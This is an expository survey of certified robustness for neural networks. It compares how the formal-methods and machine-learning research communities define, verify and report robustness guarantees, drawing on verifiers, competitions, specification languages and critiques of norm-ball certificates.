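# The split between formal methods and machine learning in certified neural network robustness

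## Local robustness and the words used to describe a guarantee

Certified robustness is the study of guarantees that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. Testing can show that a traffic-sign network reads many altered photographs correctly, while a certificate covers every alteration of one photograph within a stated limit, including untested ones. Two research communities produce such certificates: the formal-methods community, which proves properties of hardware and software and publishes mainly at conferences such as CAV (Computer-Aided Verification) and TACAS, and the machine-learning community, which publishes mainly at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Both call networks "certified", but the meaning of the word can vary from one paper to the next.

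Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, test two defences that both certify local robustness. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Its guarantee covers changes to the input up to a given Euclidean length and holds with high probability. CROWN-IBP trains a network so that a program can compute firm limits on its outputs. Its guarantee covers changes up to a given size in each pixel and is deterministic.

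### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072, since each pixel has red, green and blue values. Many networks in this field alternate weighted sums with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

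*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with a change too small to see that alters a network's prediction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an arithmetic explanation. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have an average magnitude of m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by ε·m·n. Each input changes by only ε, but the shift grows with n. With 3,072 inputs and an ε of 2/255, the shift is about 24 times the average magnitude of the weights. A one-step attack based on this idea changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, with an ε of 0.007.

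To prove anything about such changes, one has to say which of them count. The usual choice is the maximum norm, which measures a change by its largest effect on any single coordinate. The allowed inputs around x then form the set

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j }.

Mathematicians call this set a ball, although in two dimensions it is a square. With the Euclidean norm, it would be a circle. The number ε is the perturbation radius.

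Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers commonly rescale to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a radius of 2/255 lets every value move by up to two steps in either direction, so a 140 may become anything from 138 to 142. Even in whole steps, an image with 3,072 values has about 5³⁰⁷² permitted variants, a number with more than 2,000 digits, which is too many to check one at a time. The definition also covers all the fractional values in between. A radius is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs. GoogLeNet's 0.007 corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after that network's own rescaling, whereas one step on the scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.004.

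### The property and its margin

Local robustness at an input x with correct label y is the statement

for every x′ in B(x, ε): the highest-scoring class of f(x′) is y.

This definition appears in almost identical symbols in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey from the formal-methods side, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), a study of how to train certifiable networks. An input in the ball that violates the statement is called an adversarial example or, in verification, a counterexample.

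Local robustness concerns a single input, so a proof for one test image implies nothing about the next. Calling a whole network "certified" is shorthand for a collection of such proofs.

Definitions also differ on whether the network's answer must be correct. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), robustness means only that the answer stays the same. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate of this kind bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, so even an input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate. A classifier that gives every input the same answer would be certified at every point but useless. The formula above rules this out by requiring the correct label. Certified accuracy, the usual measure in machine learning, also rules it out when it counts only certified inputs that the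 network classifies correctly.

A statement about infinitely many inputs is awkward to handle, so verifiers turn it into a question about one number. The margin at x′ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The quantity of interest is its minimum over the ball:

M = minimum over x′ in B(x, ε) and i ≠ y of [ f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) ].

If M is positive, the correct class scores highest everywhere in the ball, so the network is robust there. If M is negative, some input in the ball gets the wrong label. If M is zero, two classes tie, and by the usual convention the network is not certified.

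A small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang's survey shows the reduction at work. It has two inputs, four ReLU units and two output scores:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

At the input (1, 0) the scores are 4 and −9, so the network picks the first class with a margin of 13. If both inputs can vary by up to 0.5, the margin is lowest at the corner (0.5, 0.5), where the scores are 1 and −2. The lowest margin, M, is therefore 3, and the network is robust at this radius. It is robust at every radius below 1, but at a radius of 1 the ball includes the point (0, 0), where both scores are zero, so the certificate fails.

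With four units, one can find the minimum by hand. But each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with k of them can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, each with its own linear formula. The networks of ACAS Xu, a well-known benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, have only 300 ReLUs each. Computing M exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen and colleagues note, and every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Computing a lower bound on M takes less computation, and if that bound is positive, M must be positive too, which completes the proof.

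### The answers a verifier can give

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a network. In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, each task is called an "instance" and consists of one network, one property and one time limit. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a run can end in a proof, a refutation, the answer "unknown", a timeout or a software error. The competition labels a result SAT if a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none does, so UNSAT means that the property holds.

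A refutation is the easiest answer to check, because the verifier supplies a counterexample and anyone can run the network on it and look at the label. The competition doesn't require comparable evidence for a proof, though its organisers hope to require it eventually. "Unknown" means that the verifier finished without settling the question, and a timeout means that it ran out of time, so neither result is evidence against the network.

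Unsettled cases are common enough to matter. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. It reached no answer on 2,994 of them, about 5%, and on the worst of the six networks the share was 14%. Researchers treat such cases differently. The competition awards no points for them, and certified accuracy counts them as failures. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which used the same verifier with a limit of 45 seconds per query, excluded timeouts from its robustness statistics. All three choices are defensible, but they give different results.

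### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves the property in every instance. A complete verifier can still reach the time limit without an answer, as α,β-CROWN did above.

The four-unit network shows how a method can be sound without being complete. Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to compute a lower bound on M, keeps one interval per unit and ignores how the units depend on one another. Around (1, 0) with a radius of 0.25, it gives a first score of at least 2 and a second of at most −4, hence a margin of at least 6. The true minimum is 7.5, so the bound is loose but still proves robustness. At a radius of 0.5, the intervals are so wide that they allow both scores to be zero. The bound on the margin drops to 0 and the method returns "unknown", although the network is robust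 there with a margin of 3.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, is an incomplete verifier. It first looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries two forms of bound propagation that are tighter than intervals but can still fail to prove a property that holds. If the bounds prove the property, it returns UNSAT, and otherwise "unknown". On a benchmark of 60 instances about networks that approximate controllers, it proved 14 of the 59 properties that hold, while nine other tools settled all 60 instances.

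One of those nine was SobolBox, which is unsound. It treats the network as a black box, sampling points spread evenly over the allowed inputs and searching from the most promising ones for extreme outputs. It then takes the range of outputs it found as the network's range. The true range may be wider, and a violation may lie in the part that the search missed. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On the controller benchmark, all of them were correct. On an image-generation benchmark, SobolBox incurred two penalties, though the published results do not separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples. An unsound tool may be right most of the time, but its answers still need the second check that a proof is meant to make unnecessary.

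A verifier can also be complete without being sound, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024) lists this case in a table of the four combinations. The extreme example is a program that answers "proved" to every question. It leaves nothing unsettled and misses no true property, but it is worthless because it also answers "proved" when a property is false. A certificate therefore needs soundness, while completeness determines how many certificates one can hope to get. Both definitions assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform.

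Machine-learning researchers use the vocabulary even more loosely. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, counts both deterministic and probabilistic methods as robustness verification. A deterministic method never certifies an input that has an adversarial example nearby, while a probabilistic method avoids that error with a fixed probability, such as 99.9%. Probabilistic methods fail the strict definition of soundness, however small the chance of error, but the survey's definition treats their output as a certificate like any other.

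### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Researchers measured robustness by attacking networks before they had practical verifiers, and they still do. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a point in the ball and takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, returning to the ball whenever a step leads outside. M is at most the smallest margin among the points visited, so an attack bounds M from above, whereas a proof needs a bound from below. If the attack finds a negative margin, the network is not robust at that input. If it finds only positive margins, a point it did not visit may still have a negative one. As *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) puts it, "we have no idea whether one will be found".

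A failed attack does not show whether the network is robust or the search was poor. For the 2026 competition, the team behind α,β-CROWN contributed SoundnessBench, a set of 60 synthetic instances, some with counterexamples planted where PGD has trouble finding them. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD for its refutations, found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck, a tool by a different team, found 39. Because the benchmark was designed to defeat attacks, this result does not indicate how often they fail elsewhere. Attacks are often effective. On the 60 instances that Kaulen drew from image classifiers with certified training, SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as any other tool.

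It takes different evidence to refute a robustness claim based on attacks than one based on proof. Jung and Szyller observe that a single adversarial example does not contradict a report of, say, 90% accuracy under attack, since that figure already allows for failures. A certificate, however, is wrong if even one counterexample exists inside the certified radius.

Both communities accept this distinction and start from the formula for local robustness. They differ in the property they set out to prove, how they prove it, the number they report, the standard of soundness they apply, and the rules under which they publish.

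## How two research communities came to work on one problem

Formal methods began in the late 1960s with pen-and-paper proofs about small programs. The aim is to state what a program must do and then prove that it does so in every case. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how the aircraft industry now uses such proofs to certify flight software, under a standard that emphasises sound methods. Researchers from this tradition treated neural networks as one more kind of program to check. Machine-learning researchers started from a failure in networks they had trained, in which a change to the input too small to see could alter the answer.

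### Rules for a robot arm and an aircraft

In 2010, three years before the term "adversarial example" appeared, Pulina and Tacchella presented *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* at the CAV conference. They believed their work was the first formal verification of a machine-learned function. Their network had three hidden neurons and predicted the position of a robot arm's hand along one axis from the angles of six joints. In all 141 training examples, the position lay within 0.35 metres of the centre. Pulina and Tacchella asked whether any permitted combination of angles could make the network predict a position outside that range.

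To check whether a network could violate a property, researchers enclosed its smooth activation function in a staircase of boxes and passed the resulting constraints to a solver. If the solver found no violation for the boxes, the network had none either. If it found one, they tested it on the real network. If it was a false alarm, they made the boxes smaller and ran the solver again.

The network failed the test. Its typical error was only 2.4 centimetres, but some inputs pushed the prediction beyond 0.55 metres, and the tightest limit Pulina and Tacchella could prove was 0.575 metres. On one check, making the boxes 100 times narrower for greater precision raised the solver's running time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours. Pulina and Tacchella then added the false alarms to the training data and retrained the network, which brought the provable limit down to 0.45 metres. Later formal work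 mostly did not involve training; the large majority of the methods that Urban and Miné review verify already trained networks.

Seven years later, also at CAV, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with a practical purpose. An early version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. The table could be replaced by 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Katz and colleagues checked whether the networks obey rules that an engineer could write down, for example that they never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead.

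Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Simplex cannot handle a ReLU, and a network with 300 of them has far too many combinations of states to check one by one. Reluplex lets the input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent, then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a ReLU into cases only after several corrections have failed to fix it. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and none of four general-purpose logic solvers solved more than two.

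The main results were verdicts on ten properties. After about 110 hours of computation, one property had been proved on 41 of the 45 networks, and the checks on the other four had timed out. Another property failed on 35 networks, although Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable. A third check found an input on which a network contradicted the original table. A smaller experiment tested local robustness on one network, with five input points and five radii. For one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Verifiers have since become far faster. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances in the 2026 competition.

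### A specification for images

Nobody can write comparable rules for photographs or handwriting, so there is no specification for a verifier to prove. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) gives the example of a rule for telling a 2 from a 7 in all common handwriting styles.

"Looks like a 2" cannot be written as a formula, but adversarial examples suggested a substitute that can. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues presented pairs of images that look alike but receive different labels from a network. If such a pair counts as an error, then every image very close to a correctly labelled one should receive the same label. This requirement is called local robustness.

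Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues took their question directly from this work in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016, published at CAV 2017). Szegedy and colleagues had looked for misclassified images by optimisation, which can miss them. Huang and colleagues wanted a search guaranteed to find one if it existed. They replaced the continuous region around an image with a finite grid of steps and used Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, to carry the analysis from layer to layer. Their networks ranged from a digit classifier with 600,000 parameters to VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million. The errors they found included a slightly altered stop sign that a network classified as a speed limit. In a test on 500 digit images, their tool at its most thorough setting found a misclassification for 98% of them, about as many as two standard attacks.

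The two CAV papers of 2017 criticised each other's approach. Katz and colleagues objected that Huang and colleagues checked only a grid of points, so a verdict of "safe" holds only if those points represent everything between them. Huang and colleagues replied that Reluplex, the method of Katz and colleagues, had handled networks with 300 ReLUs, while their own digit classifier had 630,016. Both objections were fair. The guarantee of Huang and colleagues requires steps small enough that the label cannot change undetected between neighbouring points, and they conceded that computing such steps is impractical. On the digit classifier, they varied at most 450 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer.

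Ehlers, writing for the formal-methods conference ATVA, contributed an idea that spread to both communities. Suppose that the input c of a ReLU must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, and call its output d. The graph of the function is a bent line, which Ehlers enclosed in a triangle:

d ≥ 0,  d ≥ c,  d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

If l is −1 and u is 3, an input of 0 has a true output of 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.75. This approximation is loose, but it makes every condition linear, so a linear-programming solver can check them all together. If no values inside the triangles violate the property, the network cannot violate it either. Ehlers used the triangles to rule out many combinations of ReLU states at once and tested the method on collision avoidance and handwritten digits.

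Gehr, Mirman and colleagues gave up completeness to verify larger networks. In *AI2* (2018), they used abstract interpretation to try to prove robustness for realistic image classifiers. They took a geometric shape containing every allowed input and pushed it through the network one layer at a time, always keeping it large enough to contain every possible value. The method produced useful proofs on 20 networks, including convolutional ones that earlier verifiers could not handle, and was much faster than solver-based tools. The team were programming-languages researchers, but they published the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

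### Defences that come with a proof

Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers had been trying to train networks that resist attack. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, noted that these defences lacked thorough evaluation and often could not even detect adversarial examples. The survey contrasted them with automated reasoning, which works on a network without modifying it but struggles with large ones.

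Two papers from 2018 combined training with proof. In one of them, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, published at ICLR, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang derived an upper bound on how far any attack could raise the score of a wrong class in a network with one hidden layer. They then trained the network to keep that bound low. On handwritten digits, they could guarantee that no attack within a radius of 0.1 would cause more than 35% test error.

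Wong and Kolter asked the same question about deeper networks in their ICML paper, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They enclosed each ReLU in the same triangle Ehlers had used. They then bounded the resulting linear program using its dual, a companion problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound, rather than solving the program exactly. Computing this bound is similar to a backward pass through the network, so they could do it at every training step. Their convolutional digit classifier had a guaranteed test error below 5.8% at the same radius of 0.1.

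By 2018, the two communities were studying the same property and even using the same relaxation, but for different purposes. Ehlers wanted to determine whether a given network satisfied the property, while Wong and Kolter could change the network and wanted a guarantee that covered as many test images as possible.

### What researchers say about the split

The call for the 2019 AAAI Spring Symposium on Verification of Neural Networks described the scattering of results as a problem, with papers appearing in "several research communities, including formal verification, security and privacy, systems, and AI". A simple division into two communities can therefore mislead. AI2, for example, was a formal-methods technique published at a security conference. The call named eight people, including Pulina, Huang, Barrett, Katz and Martin Vechev, a co-author of AI2, but nobody from the two certified-defence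 papers.

Caterina Urban, who works on abstract interpretation, complained in the abstracts of two 2024 talks, *Formal Methods for Machine Learning* and *Abstract Domains for Machine Learning Verification*, that much formal work on machine learning had proceeded with "minimal dialogue and collaboration with the ML community, where it often goes underappreciated". The wording is the same in both abstracts, so they count as one judgement, from the formal methods side.

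In their proposal for WFVML, a workshop on formal verification and machine learning planned for NeurIPS 2024, the organizers attributed limited contact to different audiences and "conferences of choice". They were describing a slightly different gap, between researchers who verify machine-learning systems and researchers who use machine learning to verify ordinary software. They also had a reason to stress the gap, because they were proposing a meeting to close it. These statements show that researchers felt divided, but they do not measure how far apart the communities were.

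### Where the papers appear

Researchers published in the other community's venues more often than the complaints imply. At NeurIPS in 2016, a year before the CAV papers, Bastani and colleagues presented a method that measured robustness with linear programming. Katz and colleagues pointed out that it considered only regions so small that no ReLU changes state. In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev turned the abstract interpretation used in AI2 into a training method and published it at ICML.

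At NeurIPS the same year, Bunel and colleagues showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that two exact methods, Reluplex and Ehlers's solver, are both forms of branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases. By recombining parts of these methods, they built a verifier about 100 times faster than its predecessors. α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with fast bound propagation from the machine learning community.

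Ladner and colleagues list the papers behind each of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. For seven tools, the list includes the team's own work published at established conferences or in journals, beyond short papers about their competition entries.

| Tool | Place in 2026 | Formal methods, software and control | Machine learning and vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | TACAS | NeurIPS, ICLR |
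| PyRAT | 3 | SAS | none |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | CAV, FSE | NeurIPS, CVPR |
| NNV | 5 | CAV, FM | NeurIPS |
| CORA | 6 | NFM, HSCC | ICLR, TMLR |
| ACT | 10 | FM, DATE | none |
| nnenum | 11 | CAV, NFM | none |

Four of the seven teams have published on both sides, and none has published only in machine learning. The NeuralSAT group at George Mason University, whose tool adapts the architecture of logic solvers to neural networks, moves most freely between the two fields. Its papers include one at CAV, two at the software-engineering conference FSE and three at NeurIPS. α,β-CROWN came from machine learning. Most of its papers appeared at NeurIPS, but the one that extends branch and bound beyond ReLU networks appeared at TACAS in 2025. Zico Kolter, who co-developed the 2018 certified defence, is one of its authors.

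Some of the other teams show that people who build verifiers now care little where a method comes from. Bright, from the University of Kent, combines a technique from the programming-languages conference POPL with two from machine-learning papers. Vibecheck, which came second, has no conference paper. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and its listed references are a blog post and a code repository.

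This sample is biased towards contact between the communities, because teams that enter a competition held alongside CAV have already chosen to take part in a formal-methods event, and researchers who only train certifiable networks have no verifier to enter. The table also cannot refute Urban's complaint about attention, because a paper at NeurIPS does not show that machine-learning researchers read the related work at CAV.

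The researchers do not divide cleanly into two groups. Venues separate the work more clearly, since three of the seven teams have no listed paper at a major machine-learning conference, but work from each community also appears in the other's venues. The most consistent difference is what counts as a result. Katz and colleagues reported verdicts and running times for named properties, while Wong and Kolter reported a limit on the error over a whole test set. Konstantin Kaulen now works to both standards. He publishes on certified training at ICML, where the usual result is a percentage of test images, and helps run the competition, which scores solved instances.

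## What each community asks to be proved

Katz and colleagues checked rules written for one aircraft system, while Wong and Kolter applied a single formula to every image in a test set. A certificate covers only the property that its author chose to verify.

### A rule for one aircraft system

ACAS Xu bases its advice on seven quantities: the distance ρ and direction θ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading ψ relative to one's own, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Its designers divided the last two into steps and trained one network for each combination, giving 45 networks with five inputs each. The advisories are "clear of conflict" and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually choose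 the highest.

Property 3 states that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards one's own aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". To write this in symbols, let R be the set of inputs in which each of the five measurements lies in an interval chosen by the engineers. A θ near zero puts the intruder ahead, and a ψ near half a turn points it at one's own aircraft. With s for a score, the property is

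for every input in R: s(clear) > min{ s(weak left), s(strong left), s(weak right), s(strong right) }.

The verifier searches for a counterexample, a point in R where no other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues tested 42 networks and proved the property for all of them in just under eight hours of computation. The proof covers every point in R, whereas earlier certification relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

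The property rules out only one of five advisories. A network could satisfy it and still recommend a weak turn where only a strong one would help. The proof does not cover encounters outside R or faulty sensors, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision. The engineers' rules can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues excused the 35 networks that rated "clear of conflict" the worst option for a slower, distant intruder, because these networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

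### A ball around each test image

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For a test photograph x of a cat and a radius of 2/255, the robustness property is

for every x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ 2/255 and 0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1 for j = 1, …, 3,072: f_cat(x′) > f_i(x′) for each of the other nine classes i.

The condition 0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1 keeps every colour value legal, so a black pixel can only become lighter.

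The formula works equally well for a truck if the photograph and label are changed, because nothing in it describes a cat. Anyone with labelled images can therefore produce thousands of specifications without consulting an expert. But the formula does not cover a small rotation or a one-pixel shift, which can change many pixel values by far more than 2/255.

A new photograph of a cat would fall inside the ball only if each of its 3,072 values were within two steps of the old one's. The balls around all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images together fill less than one part in 10⁵⁵³⁹ of the space of possible inputs. This figure exaggerates the problem, because most of that space is noise that no camera would record. But ordinary new photographs also lie outside the balls.

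The two kinds of property do not correspond neatly to the two communities. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) observe in *The CAISAR Platform* that formal verification of machine learning has itself focused on local robustness.

### Inputs outside the test set

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) used 385 photographs taken by a small robotic car to train a network to find the centre of a Lego road. They then tried to verify that slight changes to a photograph would not move the predicted point much. For one photograph and a perturbation radius of 0.01, the verifier NNV could establish only that the point lay somewhere in the image. They concluded that, except in simple problems with few inputs such as ACAS Xu, verification usually covers only the area around the available data and gives no real guarantee for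 unseen data.

Statistics can provide a weaker guarantee, as Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) explain in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* Suppose that the test images are a random sample of the images the network will meet, and that a verifier certifies 60% of 10,000 of them as both robust and correctly classified. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the probability that this share differs by more than t from the true share among all the images the network will meet is at most 2·exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of test images. For n = 10,000 and t = 0.0136, the bound is about 5%, so the true share is between 58.6% and 61.4% with 95% confidence. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attacker limited to the certified radius can reduce the network's expected accuracy below the true share, provided that images with different correct labels are at least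 two radii apart.

This result is about an average, so it does not show which new images are safe. It also fails if the images in use differ systematically from the test set. Within R, the ACAS Xu proof does not depend on how the inputs are distributed.

### Four definitions of robustness

Researchers prove different properties even for a ball around one image. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021, published at CAV in 2022) separates four definitions of robustness and matches each to a training method. In the table, x is the original image, f(x) is the network's output, and η, δ and L are limits that an engineer chooses.

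| Definition | Requirement for every x′ within ε of x | Training that aims at it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class scores highest | Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct class has a probability above η | Logical constraints, which add a penalty for breaking a formula |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | Adversarial training, which trains on the worst alterations an attack can find; logical constraints |
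| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖ | Limits on how steeply the output can change; logical constraints |

Adversarial training only loosely matches standard robustness. It compares the output for an altered image with the correct label, while standard robustness compares it with the output for the original image, even if that output was wrong.

Some of the definitions imply others. A Lipschitz robust network also has standard robustness with δ = εL, because its output can move by at most εL within the ball. Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and L = 1, a network whose output moves by 0.08 when the input moves by 0.001 can meet the standard definition but not the Lipschitz one. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is at least 0.5, because no other class can then be more probable.

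Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a network gives a blurry digit a 51% chance of being a 7. Suppose δ allows this probability to change by up to 10 percentage points. If a small change to the image raises it to 91%, the network fails the standard definition but can still be classification-robust, because the label stays the same. If the probability never changes by more than two points but can fall to 49%, making 9 more likely than 7, the network meets the standard definition but is not classification-robust.

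Casadio and colleagues think the standard definition works better in both cases, because an uncertain image should be allowed to change class and a jump in confidence is an error. But a program that uses only the label would be unaffected by the jump and could go wrong because of the two-point drop. The choice of definition depends on how the larger system uses the output.

The choice of definition had a large effect on the results of their experiments. They trained small networks on German traffic signs and checked 200 test images with the verifier Marabou at a radius of 0.1. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness met the standard definition on 97% of the images, classification robustness on 4.5% and Lipschitz robustness on none. The 97% is partly due to a loose limit, since they let the output move by 10 on scores that ran from −100 to 100.

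A network may therefore fail verification because its developers trained it for one property and later checked another. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for training and verification, translating its "and" and "or" into smooth arithmetic that training can optimise. On handwritten digits, they verified classification robustness for 46% of test instances on average, with wide variation. An older translation called DL2 reached at most about 10%, and ordinary training reached 0%.

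They also applied the method to rules that encode knowledge about images. One of their networks identifies which faces of a die are visible in a picture, and the rule forbids physically impossible combinations, such as a 2 together with the 5 on the opposite side. Engineers can therefore write some meaningful rules for images, although this one still applies only within a ball around each picture in the data.

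### Specification as a programming-language problem

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that mismatches of this kind come from missing language support. In their view, a network cannot learn robustness from data alone because the property concerns inputs that are not in the data, so developers have to state it. Developers currently state it twice, once as a penalty during training and once as a query to a verifier, and nothing ensures that the two agree. The network also exists in two forms, since training uses rounded arithmetic and many verifiers reason about exact real numbers.

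Another mismatch arises when a network is part of a larger program, which often rescales an image's colour values before passing them to the network. If the program divides every value by 0.25, a radius of 2/255 on the image becomes 8/255 at the network's input, and a query that still uses 2/255 covers only a quarter of the intended radius. The file that describes the network may not record the rescaling.

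Cordeiro and colleagues propose a single high-level language that a compiler translates into both a training objective and verifier queries. Two prototypes cover parts of this. Vehicle can export a proved property for use in a proof about the whole system. Alberti and colleagues' CAISAR platform translates one specification for nine verification tools and can load a dataset directly.

The evidence for the diagnosis is good, but it comes from a small group of researchers. Komendantskaya, Daggitt and Katz co-wrote both the four-definitions paper and the programming-language paper, and Daggitt also helped to develop Vehicle. A better language could ensure that training and verification use the same rule about cats, but someone would still have to think of the rule.

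### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

Verifiers in the competition read properties in the VNN-LIB format. A version 1.0 query describes a counterexample by setting limits on the inputs X and conditions on the outputs Y of one network, which is stored in a separate file. This suits both properties worked out above. But the format has no shorthand for whole images, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness property written in one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 also had no formal syntax, so different tools accepted different variants.

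In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) precisely define the syntax and meaning of a new version of VNN-LIB and check the definitions with Agda, a proof assistant. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and constrain values in their hidden layers. It can also state that two declarations refer to the same network, or to two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after compression.

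A query can relate two inputs by declaring the same network twice. Suppose a network estimates braking distance from speed and other measurements. To check that the estimate never falls as speed rises, a user declares two copies, requires the second speed to be higher and the other inputs to be equal, and has the verifier search for a case where the second estimate is lower. Global robustness has the same form. It requires that any two inputs within a set distance of each other produce close outputs. Global robustness covers unseen inputs, but it is much harder to prove. Katz and colleagues described it in 2017 but could prove it only for small networks.

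Researchers could already check some such properties by merging the networks into one file, but the verifier could not then reuse results about one copy for the other, and nobody would deploy the merged file.

Accounts differ on whether nonlinear constraints are new in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among its features, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. The new grammar clearly allows a query to multiply two variables, as in x₁·x₂ ≤ 1. Cordeiro and colleagues describe version 1.0 as limited to linear arithmetic, but it had no formal definition, so its exact limits depended on the tool.

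In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version 2.0 specification, and some in the second track had only that version. Tools could read most of the version 2.0 specifications and used version 1.0 for the rest. Version 2.0 still refers to tensor elements one at a time and cannot load a dataset, so an image query is as long as it was in version 1.0.

### What a norm-ball certificate is worth

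In a 2025 ICML paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide more security theatre than security. One of their reasons is that a network can certify an input that an attacker has already altered. If a network certifies its answers at a radius of 2/255 and an attacker changes an image by 6/255, far enough to land well inside the region of a wrong class, the network may certify the wrong answer. An attacker who can see the certified radius also learns where not to look for adversarial examples, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

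They also point out that an attacker need not use the norm that the defender chose. Suppose an image has 3,072 values and a certificate covers all changes up to a Euclidean length of 0.5. If an attacker can change every value by up to the same amount, the certificate guarantees safety only when that amount is at most 0.5/√3,072, which is about 0.009, or 2.3 steps on the 255-step scale. Rotations may exceed the limits in both norms. They argue that the word "guarantee" hides such limits and may lead users to neglect other protection.

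They consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this but maintain that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. The second is that certificates are still research tools for specialists. They answer that specialists also need to know the limits, and that non-technical readers may think the claims they hear are stronger than they are.

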